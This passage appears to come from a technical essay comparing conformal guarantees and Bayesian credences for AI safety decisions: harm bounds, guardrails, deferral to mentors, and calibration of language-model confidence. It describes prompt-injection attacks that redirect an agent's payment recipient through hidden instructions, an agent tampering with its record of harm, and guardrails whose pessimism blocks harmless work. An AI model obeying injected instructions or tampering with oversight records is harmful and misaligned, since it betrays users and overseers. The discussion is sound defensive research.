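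Datta and colleagues also object that the conformal set for a given case can change even when the distribution of outcomes for that case has not. In their example, a feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 + x. The forecast is always zero, and the nonconformity score is its absolute error. They compare a population in which every x is equally common with one in which low values are more common (a Beta(2, 5) distribution).

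With plenty of calibration data and a 90 percent target, the interval is about ±2.51 in the first population and ±2.13 in the second, whatever the value of x. At x = 1, outcomes have the same distribution in both populations, but the intervals cover about 79 percent of them in the first and 71 percent in the second. A Bayesian who knew the noise level would use ±3.29 at x = 1 in both populations.

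The threshold depends on the population partly because marginal coverage is an average over cases, which varies with the cases that come up, and partly because of the choice of score. If the operator divides each error by 1 + x before calibrating, the scores have the same distribution at every x and the threshold no longer depends on the population. The Bayesian's advantage in this example comes from knowing the noise level, which a conformal method can also use.

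The dependence matters when someone reuses a threshold on a different mix of cases, as under the covariate shift described earlier.

### What ranks leave out

Hill's rule uses the ranks of the observations and ignores the distances between them. Czuber's 19 counts ranged from 10 to 22, so the rule gives a 5 percent chance that the next count is below 10. It doesn't distribute that 5 percent among the lower values, so the chance of a count below 5 could be anything from 0 to 5 percent. (Arthur Dempster developed a theory of such upper and lower probabilities in the 1960s.) The chance is about 0.2 percent under the normal model used earlier and about 0.01 percent under the urn's true distribution. An agent would pay very different prices for insurance against a count below 5 depending on which of these probabilities it used.

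Datta and colleagues derive a general version from a theorem by David Blackwell. If a summary of the data omits anything relevant to the unknown quantities, there is at least one decision problem in which the best rule based on the summary does worse than the best rule based on the full data. They don't estimate how large the loss is in practice. Kiyani and colleagues showed that there is no loss for an agent who cares only about value at risk and receives well-designed sets. The theorem also applies only if the operator discards everything except the ranks, and an operator who conformalises a model still has the model.

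They also prove that conformal rules coincide with Bayesian ones only in a "meagre" (topologically negligible) set of cases. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof uses no property of Bayesian rules. It shows that the conformal rules are themselves a meagre part of all possible prediction rules, so their overlap with any other class is meagre as well.

### Bayesian scores inside a conformal method

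The two approaches can also work together. The coverage guarantee holds for any score, so the score can come from a Bayesian model. Larry Wasserman suggested an early version over a decade ago, and Deliu and Liseo set out the full procedure:

1. Take a candidate outcome for the new case and add it to the data as though it had happened.
2. Update the Bayesian model on the enlarged data set.
3. Compute the posterior predictive density of every outcome in the enlarged set, including the candidate.
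4. Keep the candidate unless its density is among the lowest alpha or so of the scores.
5. Repeat for every candidate.

The prior and the model then affect the size of the sets, but not their marginal coverage. Deliu and Liseo point to estimates for small areas, where a statistician may have only a few observations from each district. A prior that draws on neighbouring districts can make the intervals shorter.

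Fong and Holmes avoid refitting the model for every candidate by drawing one large sample of parameter values from the posterior and reweighting it for each candidate. Each parameter value is weighted in proportion to the probability density it gives that candidate. In Wu and colleagues' test on data from 442 diabetes patients, calibration took 7.8 seconds with Fong and Holmes's method and 0.002 seconds with plain split conformal prediction.

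Density scores help most when the likely outcomes form separate clusters. Wu and colleagues simulated outcomes from two equally likely clusters, 4 units apart and each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The smallest set that covers 80 percent of outcomes is a pair of short intervals with a total length of 2.05, but a single interval must also cover the gap between them. Split conformal prediction with absolute errors produced intervals with an average length of 4.82, compared with 2.07 for Wu and colleagues' density-based sets. Applying Snell and Griffiths's rule to the same kind of score gave 2.06, so the gain came from the score rather than from how the method set its threshold.

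Wu and colleagues also claim that their method guarantees at least 80 percent coverage for 80 percent of calibration sets. They attribute this guarantee to conformal risk control, which bounds only the average across calibration sets, and their diabetes results cast doubt on the claim. With about 77 calibration patients, a rule that met this standard by the exact binomial bound would average about 85 percent coverage. Their method averaged 80.1 percent with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which suggests that coverage fell below 80 percent in about half of the splits, while the guarantee allows at most a fifth.

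### A probability model with a final check

Datta and colleagues recommend separating the two methods more strictly. A probability model represents the system's beliefs, is updated on new evidence and supplies the credences for decisions. The operator applies a conformal guarantee only at the end, as a check on what the system is about to do, and never feeds the result back into the model as a belief.

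In the running example, the system would assign each request a credence of harm and act when it was below 1.6 percent. Before deployment, the operator would test that policy on labelled cases. Suppose the system would act on 500 of them, and the operator wants to certify a selective risk of at most 1.6 percent with a delta of 10 percent. Under the exact binomial bound, the policy passes if at most four of the 500 are harmful. It would pass 89 percent of the time if the model is right and the true rate among these cases is 0.5 percent, but less than once in 1,000 attempts if the model is wrong and the true rate is 3 percent.

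A policy that fails the check needs a lower threshold or a better model, but the operator can't tell which from the check. Passing certifies only the policy the operator tested, on requests like those in the test. If the model later learns from new data and its credences shift, the system will act on different requests, so the operator has to run the check again on fresh cases.

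## What can either say about harms that have never been observed?

A check on labelled cases works by counting harmful actions, but for the worst kinds of harm there may be none to count. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 trials of a new kind of action and none of them does any harm. The methods described so far give these results:

| Method | After 1,000 harmless trials | Harmless trials needed to reach one in a million |
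|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Average risk of at most 1/1,001 | 999,999 |
| Exact 95% upper limit | Harm rate of at most 0.3% | About 3 million |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | Credence of 1/1,002 in harm on the next trial | 999,998 |
| Bayesian, Beta(0.01, 1) prior | Credence of about 1/100,000 | 9,999 |

The conformal figure is again an average over data sets, not the chance of harm given the 1,000 results. Suppose a box holds 1,001 tickets, one of them marked "harm", and they are drawn at random one by one. Before the first draw, the chance that the marked ticket comes last is 1/1,001, but after 1,000 blank tickets the last one is certain to be marked. The second row is the exact binomial bound described earlier, with a delta of 5 percent.

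The last column matters when the stakes are high. If a harm would be a million times as large as the benefit of acting, and the alternative is to do nothing, acting is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below about one in a million. Three of the methods need at least a million trials to reach that threshold, while the Beta(0.01, 1) prior needs about 10,000.

That saving comes entirely from the prior, since both Bayesian rows use the same likelihood. Before any trials, the Beta(0.01, 1) prior already gives an 87 percent probability that the harm rate is below one in a million, although its mean of about 1 percent makes it look cautious. Under the uniform prior, that probability is only one in a million. The optimistic conclusion is also fragile, because a single harm among the 10,000 trials would raise the credence about a hundredfold.

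### Ultra-high dependability

Software engineers have had to assess the risk of failures they have never observed for decades. Civil aircraft systems, for example, had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined what failure-free testing could show about such a requirement, assuming a constant unknown failure rate with a flat prior. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is then t/(t + s), so a system has a 50 percent chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

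A stronger prior shortens the test needed, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. In one example, an assessor wants a 50 percent probability that a system will survive a million hours, after testing it for 1,000 hours. One prior that gives this result already puts the probability at 45.8 percent before the test, so the test raises it by about four percentage points. With another such prior, the test raises it from 49.9 to 50 percent.

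Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test itself then matter more. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the test software can't detect the harm at all, and that the expected harm rate in that case is 1 percent. No number of clean trials can then bring the credence in harm below one in 100,000, because a test that can't detect harm always comes out clean.

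They also argue that good development practice is better evidence that a system has no dangerous fault at all than that its failure rate is below a particular number. This distinction greatly affects the calculation. Suppose an operator is 90 percent sure that an action can never do harm, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over all possible harm rates. Then 332 harmless trials are enough to bring the credence in harm on the next trial below one in a million.

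### The worst prior that fits the evidence

The operator in that example may have good reasons for the 90 percent but probably has none for spreading the rest evenly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the worst answer.

If the operator states only the 90 percent, the worst prior puts all of the other 10 percent on a single harm rate, about one divided by the number of trials. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the trials, and a much lower one would do less damage. Under this prior, the operator needs about 39,300 harmless trials instead of 332. The lower figure depended on spreading the 10 percent evenly across harm rates, which nobody had argued for. The 90 percent belief is still valuable, because without it the operator would need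 a million trials, about 25 times as many.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version of this problem. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. The prior that gives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation always puts each interval's probability at a single point. When there have been no failures, each point lies as close as its interval allows to one particular rate, the most dangerous one that the test could easily have missed. The method is a version of the cautious rule of keeping several priors and acting only if acting is better under all of them.

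A Bayesian method doesn't always need more evidence than a method without a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies one to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for one hundredth of that rate and is 90 percent confident before road testing that it has achieved this. It wants to be 95 percent confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

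The worst prior puts 90 percent probability on cars that only just meet the company's goal and 10 percent on cars that are only just worse than human drivers. Those odds are 9 to 1, and the road test has to raise them to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality. A standard confidence calculation with no prior requires 275 million. If the company starts with only 10 percent confidence in its goal, the conservative method requires 476 million.

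Changing the software can remove much of this advantage. Suppose the company updates its cars after 69 million miles without a fatality. If it is 99 percent confident that the new version is at least as safe, it needs to drive that version another 19 million miles, compared with 170 million if it is 80 percent confident.

The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose an operator is 90 percent sure that harm is impossible. For the claim that the harm rate is at most one in a million, the worst prior puts the other 10 percent just above one in a million. Before any trials, that prior gives an expected harm rate of only about one in 10 million, while the same stated belief allows an expected rate of up to 10 percent. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses a worst prior for a different question will err toward optimism. All these calculations assume that trials are independent,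 and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results considerably.

### A bound over plausible theories

An AI system may need to judge an action that nobody has tried. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for this situation. A Bayesian model maintains probabilities for many theories of how the world works, and each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to do harm. The guardrail calculates a bound on harm from the theories that remain plausible and blocks the action if that bound is above a chosen limit.

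The bound must hold for the true theory, although nobody knows which one that is. Bengio and colleagues first consider independent data from a fixed distribution, for which the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. They then drop this assumption, because an agent's actions change what it observes, and prove four results. All four require that the set of theories is finite or countable and includes the true one, and that the true theory has a prior probability above zero.

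Proposition 4.2 limits how far the data can lower the posterior probability of the true theory. Let delta be the tolerated probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − delta, the true theory's posterior never falls below delta times its prior. If the prior is 0.001 and delta is 0.05, this lower bound is 0.00005.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Each new observation multiplies this reciprocal by the probability that the whole mixture of theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. When this factor is averaged over possible observations, weighted by their true probabilities, the true probabilities cancel and leave a sum of the mixture's probabilities. That sum can't exceed 1, so the reciprocal never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that never rises on average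 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the posterior has at most that chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

Proposition 4.3 uses this floor to derive a weak upper bound on the probability of harm. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then divides the largest product by delta times the true theory's prior. The result is at least as high as the true probability of harm, because the true theory is one of those considered and its posterior is above the floor.

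With a prior of 0.001 and a delta of 0.05, this division multiplies the largest product by 20,000. A theory with a posterior of 1 percent that predicts a 1 percent chance of harm would give a bound of 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Certifying that the probability of harm is below 1.6 percent would require every product to be below 0.8 in a million.

Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 give a more useful bound, based on a set of plausible theories. With theories ranked by posterior, a theory is in the set if its posterior is at least some fraction, the cutoff, of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. By Proposition 4.4, if the cutoff is below delta times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − delta. By Proposition 4.5, while the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm is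 at most the highest predicted by any theory in the set. In the last example, if no other plausible theory predicts more harm, the bound is 1 percent instead of 2 percent.

### What the bound depends on

To choose the cutoff, the operator has to assume a minimum prior for the true theory, which nobody can identify. If the operator assumes 0.001 but the true theory's prior is 0.0001, the same cutoff gives a guarantee of about 50 percent instead of 95 percent. If the prior is 0.00001, there is no guarantee. There is also no guarantee if the model leaves out the true theory.

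Given these assumptions, the bound can cover a harm that has never occurred. Suppose two theories agree about everything observed so far, but one predicts that a new kind of action will be disastrous. The data can't change the odds between them, even if it includes a million trials of other actions, so the pessimistic theory remains plausible if its prior was high enough.

Bengio and colleagues apply this to an agent that might tamper with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the system records it. They make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so both are still plausible at that point if the cutoff is low enough. If tampering is harmful under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

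The 95 percent here is a frequency guarantee about Bayesian posteriors. If the whole history were repeated under the true theory, the bound would hold in at least 95 percent of the repetitions, whichever theory that is, as long as its prior is large enough. The plausible set is like a prediction set, but it contains theories instead of outcomes and covers the truth at every moment instead of on one new case. Unlike conformal prediction, this bound needs a model that includes the truth, but it doesn't need exchangeability. As with other coverage guarantees, the 95 percent isn't necessarily the chance that the bound holds once the data are known.

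### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options. Each option had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features increased the reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start, so the true one had a prior of about 0.001. An episode lasted up to 25 choices, but if a reward exceeded a certain limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

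The guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 rejected almost every action when the cutoff was very low, so there were few explosions but little reward, while a cutoff near 1 let most actions through and explosions were frequent. At intermediate cutoffs, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious bound is better in practice than a plain credence, even when the model includes the truth and its posterior can be calculated exactly.

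A separate test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At high cutoffs, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50 percent chance of harm, the same cutoffs usually gave a bound that was too low. The overall rate was good because the bound held for less dangerous actions. Good marginal coverage can similarly hide errors in the group that matters most.

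### An agent that asks a mentor

The guardrail can only block actions, so a system that relies on it may end up doing very little. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can defer to a mentor instead, who might be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent works as follows:

1. It ranks its theories of the world by posterior and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a chosen share of the total, such as 95 percent.
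2. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward under any of those theories is highest.
3. It draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random from their posteriors, and calculates the reward it would expect from acting as the mentor would.
4. It defers if that reward exceeds the worst-case reward of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero. Otherwise, it follows its own plan.

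If the agent gives positive prior probability to the true theories of the world and of the mentor, and the actual rewards stay above some positive minimum, then the agent's own plan eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.

The main safety theorem shows that an agent that is pessimistic enough will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one its designers can't describe. In the proof, the true world has a twin that is the same until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no data can distinguish the two worlds, so the twin's posterior remains a fixed fraction of the true world's. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its theories, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or defer. The rest of the proof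 uses the same kind of inequality as Bengio and colleagues' Proposition 4.2.

This can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world has a prior of 0.001 and its twin has a hundredth of that. The agent must then keep theories that cover 99.99995 percent of the posterior to get a 95 percent guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, because the resulting data can give the true world a much higher probability when the agent takes over.

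### Is this too cautious?

Under a rule based on the worst plausible theory, one improbable theory can be enough to block an action. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.1 percent predicts that a certain kind of request is always harmful, and every other theory predicts no harm. With the utilities used throughout, carrying out the request has an expected utility of 0.98, compared with about 0.70 for deferring. An expected-utility maximiser would act, but the guardrail with a cutoff of 0.00005 would block the request. If nobody ever carries out such a request, the system may never learn that it is harmless.

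Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and they have no bound on how much such predictions could reduce a system's usefulness. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The objection is weaker when the stakes are higher. If the harm were a million times worse than the benefit, an expected-utility maximiser with a credence of 0.1 percent in the harm would also refuse to act, because that credence is 1,000 times the highest at which acting would be worthwhile. The stakes and the credence would then be enough to justify caution without the worst-case rule.

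Cohen and Hutter reply that their agent can learn from its mentor and even surpass it. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The mentor can also set precedents. Once the mentor has caused a new event and the event has turned out well, a world in which that event leads to zero reward is no longer plausible.

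This only partly answers the objection. The performance results hold in the limit and don't establish how long the agent will need its mentor, and the deferral rule doesn't account for the mentor's time. The agent is also as suspicious of beneficial new events as of harmful ones, and the theorem doesn't protect against disasters the mentor causes. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is practical only with very simple sets of theories.

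An operator who can't justify a strong prior or wait for a million trials may do better to change the system so that it needs less evidence. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that ruled out assuming a failure rate below one in 10,000 uses for safety-critical software, which meant relying on separate safety mechanisms as well. If two checks each missed one harmful action in 1,000 and their misses were independent, one in a million would get past both. But cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. If the second check missed a tenth of what the first one missed, one harmful action in 10,000 would get through.

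## How well do guarantees and confidences work on language models?

The prediction sets so far have contained labels from a short list or numbers from a range. Split conformal prediction scores every candidate outcome, but text has too many candidates to score. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens.

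Many of those texts can also be correct. If someone asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, "Kentucky" and "on a farm near Hodgenville" are both correct, so a prediction set has no single true label to contain. A person or program has to judge each answer, and any guarantee applies to that judge's verdicts.

### Sampling until a set contains a good answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, replaced the search through all possible texts with sampling:

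1. The model writes an answer.
2. The method discards the answer if the model gives it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to one already in the set. Otherwise, the answer joins the set.
3. The method stops if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. If not, it samples again, up to 20 times.

These steps use three thresholds. The operator chooses them with Learn then Test so that, with probability at least 1 − delta, a fraction of at least 1 − alpha of the sets contains an acceptable answer.

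The limit on the number of samples restricts which targets are possible. If each sample independently had a 30 percent chance of being acceptable, seven samples would include an acceptable one 92 percent of the time. If the chance were 5 percent, even 20 samples would include one only 64 percent of the time. If no combination of thresholds passes the tests, the method abstains from the whole task.

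Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. An X-ray report was acceptable if an automatic labeller found the same 14 labels in it as in a radiologist's report. A summary needed enough word overlap with one written by a person, and a trivia answer had to match a reference answer exactly. Over 100 trials, the average error rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by a rule that only counted samples.

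Such a set is useful to a person who can recognise a good answer, but less useful to a system that has to act on a single answer, because four out of five reports in a set could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single answer and make it less specific until it is probably true. "Born in Kentucky" is a safer claim than "born near Hodgenville, Kentucky" because it is true in more possible cases. An answer therefore defines a prediction set, namely all the statements that would make it true, and deleting a claim enlarges that set. The method works as follows:

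1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score, such as the number of times it appears in five other answers to the same question.
3. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest cutoff such that, at that cutoff and every higher one, all the remaining claims are correct.
4. It sorts these cutoffs and picks one by the usual rank rule. It then deletes every claim in the new answer that scores below it.

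If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that every remaining claim is correct is at least 1 − alpha. An answer with no claims left counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4. Only about a quarter of its short biographies were free of errors, and deleting about half of the claims raised that share to about 80 percent. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from around 75 percent to around 90 percent. On maths problems, deleting only a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

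Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments used only 50 questions per task. When they repeatedly split each set into 25 calibration and 25 test questions, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. In 2024 John Cherian and colleagues extended the method with guarantees that depend on the prompt, because an average over all questions can hide failures on the hard ones.

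Deletion can also leave an answer that is true but useless. When asked for the sum of three powers of the imaginary unit i, GPT-4 got one power wrong and gave the total as 3i. The filtered answer kept the correct steps for the other two powers but no longer answered the question.

### Choosing among whole answers

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping or rejecting whole answers. Another language model scores each claim between 0 and 1, assuming the claims before it are correct, and the method multiplies these scores. If the scores were the true conditional probabilities, the product would be the probability that the whole answer is correct. For example, ten claims scored 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60.

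The method treats the language model as a prior over answers and conditions on the product being above a threshold. In practice, it draws several answers, keeps those above the threshold and picks one at random. Abstaining is always an option, with a small fixed weight. If that weight is 5 percent and three of ten sampled answers pass, the system abstains about 15 percent of the time. If none passes, it always abstains.

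The result has the form of a posterior, but it is a distribution over texts, not a credence that any of them is true. Emmenegger and colleagues note that real scores are far from calibrated, so they choose the threshold by risk control. As with selective risk, more caution can increase the loss, so they calibrate on an adjusted risk curve that never rises as caution increases. The guarantee then holds however poor the scores are, though the system rejects more answers when they are poor. On biographies and maths problems, the method gave the same guarantee as deleting claims and produced more useful answers, especially when the claims depended on one another.

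### Abstaining when answers disagree

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a simpler approach in 2024. The system samples several answers to a question and abstains if they disagree too much. Conformal risk control sets the threshold for disagreement to limit the rate of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute when each one requires a long chain of reasoning. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, use only one answer. They first train a model to finish maths problems within a fixed number of tokens, rewarding it only for correct answers. They then measure how improbable each token of the written answer was under the model, and average this over the most improbable tenth of the tokens. If the average is above a calibrated cutoff, the system withholds the answer.

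They capped wrong submissions at 6.5 percent of all problems. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model gave these results on two sets of problems:

| Problems and method | Right | Wrong | Withheld or unfinished | Wrong among submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, original model forced to answer in time | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% | 27% |
| DAPO, trained model with risk control | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% | 17% |
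| Omni-MATH, trained model with risk control | 16.6% | 5.8% | 77.6% | 26% |

Without the cutoff, the trained model submitted wrong answers to 30.3 percent of Omni-MATH problems, so calibration prevented most of these errors. But about a quarter of the answers it still submitted were wrong, because the cap limits the share of all problems that get a wrong answer, not the share of submitted answers that are wrong (the selective risk).

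### How much abstention a target requires

The earlier formula for how often a system must abstain to meet a cap on selective risk has a short proof, which also covers losses other than 0 and 1. Suppose a system answers a share p of questions. Let μ be its average loss if it answered everything, and M the largest possible loss on one question. If the system meets the cap, the questions it answers contribute at most alpha × p to μ, and those it withholds contribute at most M × (1 − p). Therefore

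μ ≤ alpha × p + M × (1 − p),

which rearranges to

share withheld ≥ (μ − alpha) / (M − alpha).

With a 30 percent error rate, a target of 5 percent among the answers given, and a loss of 1 for any error, the system would have to withhold at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26 percent, of its answers. For 1,000 questions, the minimum is 264. Withholding that many would be enough only if every withheld answer was wrong, which would leave 36 errors among 736 answers.

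Real systems also withhold some correct answers. If only 60 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong, 0.6 replaces M in the formula and the system has to withhold 45 percent.

The minimum rises when M is smaller, because withholding an answer then prevents less loss. If the worst answer loses half a point and the average loss is still 0.3, the system must withhold at least 56 percent of its answers.

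Kotte calculated this minimum for tasks in which a program can check the output, such as picking out names in a text or filling in fields. At a target of 10 percent, the averages over five open-weight models were:

| Task | Average loss | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in structured fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice humanities questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text | 35.6% | 28.4% |
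| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Questions from Google searches | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Meeting the minimum doesn't ensure that an operator can certify a system. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target. At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of them. A bound that accounts for how much the losses vary certified one in 72, and a test based on betting did so in 80. In the betting test, the operator starts with one unit of money and bets on each calibration case that the average loss is below the target. If the average loss is at or above the target, the money isn't expected to grow, so growing it twentyfold is strong evidence that the system meets the target.

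The choice of bound therefore matters, but most combinations failed under all three bounds. Better answers lower the minimum. Among six models tested on names in news text, the minimum fell from 35.6 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 15.6 percent for one with 72 billion.

### Asking for help

Systems that can defer use the same calibration. In 2023 Allen Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo, a method that lets robots ask for help. A language model proposes several next actions as a multiple-choice question, and conformal prediction produces a set of plausible ones. The robot acts when the set contains one action and asks a person for help when it contains more. If someone asks for "the cup" when there are two on the table, the set should include picking up each one.

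The size of the set determines when the robot asks, so the severity of a possible mistake has no effect. The robot treats a choice between two cups the same way as a choice between two medicines unless the operator sets a different alpha for each. As with requests, errors can also concentrate in the cases where the robot acts without asking.

Jaehun Jung and colleagues applied deferral to language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. A judge that is cheaper to run gives a verdict when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger judge. Fixed sequence testing sets the confidence thresholds so that accepted verdicts rarely disagree with the human majority. To estimate confidence, the method prompts a judge repeatedly with sample ratings from different annotators and measures how much its verdicts agree, so every judgement requires several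 calls.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a primary model and a guardian, and calls each at most once. The primary model, which may be cheap or trained to be helpful, scores the possible actions. If the top action leads by more than a calibrated margin, the system takes it. Otherwise, the guardian, a more cautious model or person, chooses from the actions within that margin of the top score.

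Suppose the primary model scores three actions at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, and the margin is 0.10. The guardian then chooses between the first two. If it would rate the third action 0.9 for safety but rates the safer of the first two 0.7, the loss is 0.2. Conformal risk control picks the smallest margin that keeps the average loss at or below alpha.

Overman and Bayati tested the method with models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. It was more accurate than sending questions to the two models at random at the same total cost. That is a weak baseline, and they don't claim to beat routers built for a particular trade-off. The guarantee also depends on the guardian's scores, because a dangerous action that the guardian rates as safe counts as no loss in the calculation.

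### Risk control for tool calls

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as an email program or a payment system, and each call has several fields. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. It's often fine for an email to influence the text of the agent's reply, but the email should not change who receives a payment.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) shows that averaging over all fields can hide attacks on the important ones. If a role, such as "recipient or account", makes up a share p of all fields, capping the overall violation rate at alpha still allows a rate of up to alpha/p in that role. In the paper's data, the fields targeted by attacks made up about 12 percent of the total, so a 1 percent cap on all fields would allow about 8 percent of the target fields to be compromised. In one benchmark, the overall violation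 rate was 2.9 percent, below the 10 percent cap, but every attacked target field got through.

The method gives each role its own threshold and cap on the violation rate. A detector compares each field with the untrusted text and with the user's request, and the system blocks fields that resemble the untrusted text too closely. With a 1 percent cap, the violation rate for target fields was between 0 and 0.3 percent across six models. Methods with a single threshold either exceeded the cap, with rates of up to 21.2 percent, or lost nearly all their utility on at least one model.

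Those figures are optimistic, because the detector in that comparison had access to the attacker's intended text. Even with that access, the method's utility score was only 9.4 to 14.9 percent, so it also blocked much legitimate work.

Each role needs at least 99 calibration fields of its own for a 1 percent cap. The target role had 145 to 531 fields per model, but the credential role, which includes passwords, had at most 22. The method pools such rare roles, which brings back some of the averaging it was meant to avoid. Fields from the same episode may also be correlated, in which case the calibration set contains less information than the same number of independent fields would.

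### Can a model's confidence serve as a credence?

An expected-utility rule requires a probability that an answer is right or that an action is harmless. Several numbers that can be obtained from a language model resemble such a probability.

A language model gives each token it writes a probability, which measures how likely that wording is. If it gives "Paris" 50 percent and "It is Paris" 45 percent, neither figure is its confidence that the answer is Paris, because both wordings give the same answer. A false statement can also get high probabilities if it resembles common text.

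An operator can ask the model for a confidence score. Emmenegger and colleagues found that these scores clustered on a few values, so they added a little random noise to allow finer thresholds.

A related method asks the model whether a claim is true and measures the probability it assigns to "Yes". *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applied this method to models that describe images, and it separated true claims from false ones better than token probabilities or an external image-matching model did. The guarantee was fairly loose, though, because with 400 calibration images, correcting for up to 20,000 thresholds raised the certified limit from the nominal 10 percent to 17 percent. Fixed sequence testing could avoid most of that increase.

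Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. It is zero if all the samples agree and about 0.61 if they split seven to three. Grouping by meaning keeps different wordings of the same answer from counting as disagreement, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it in every sample, and the entropy is then zero even though the answer is wrong.

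An internal probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether the model's answer will be correct. It can use information that doesn't appear in the text, but training it requires labelled answers.

The evidence against using raw confidence as a credence is strong for the models in these tests. In Kotte's experiments, average confidence was between 74 and 97 percent, while average loss ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on the task. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, reached 0.61. This gap was largest on the tasks where the models did worst. All the models were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

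### Confident mistakes

A score can be useful for deciding when to abstain even if it isn't calibrated, as long as wrong answers usually get a higher risk score than right ones. The standard measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe on trivia questions:

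| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Many of the Qwen model's wrong answers had almost zero entropy, as did many of its right ones, so no entropy threshold can separate them. The probe gave many of the wrong answers a higher risk score, and combining the two signals generally worked better than using either alone.

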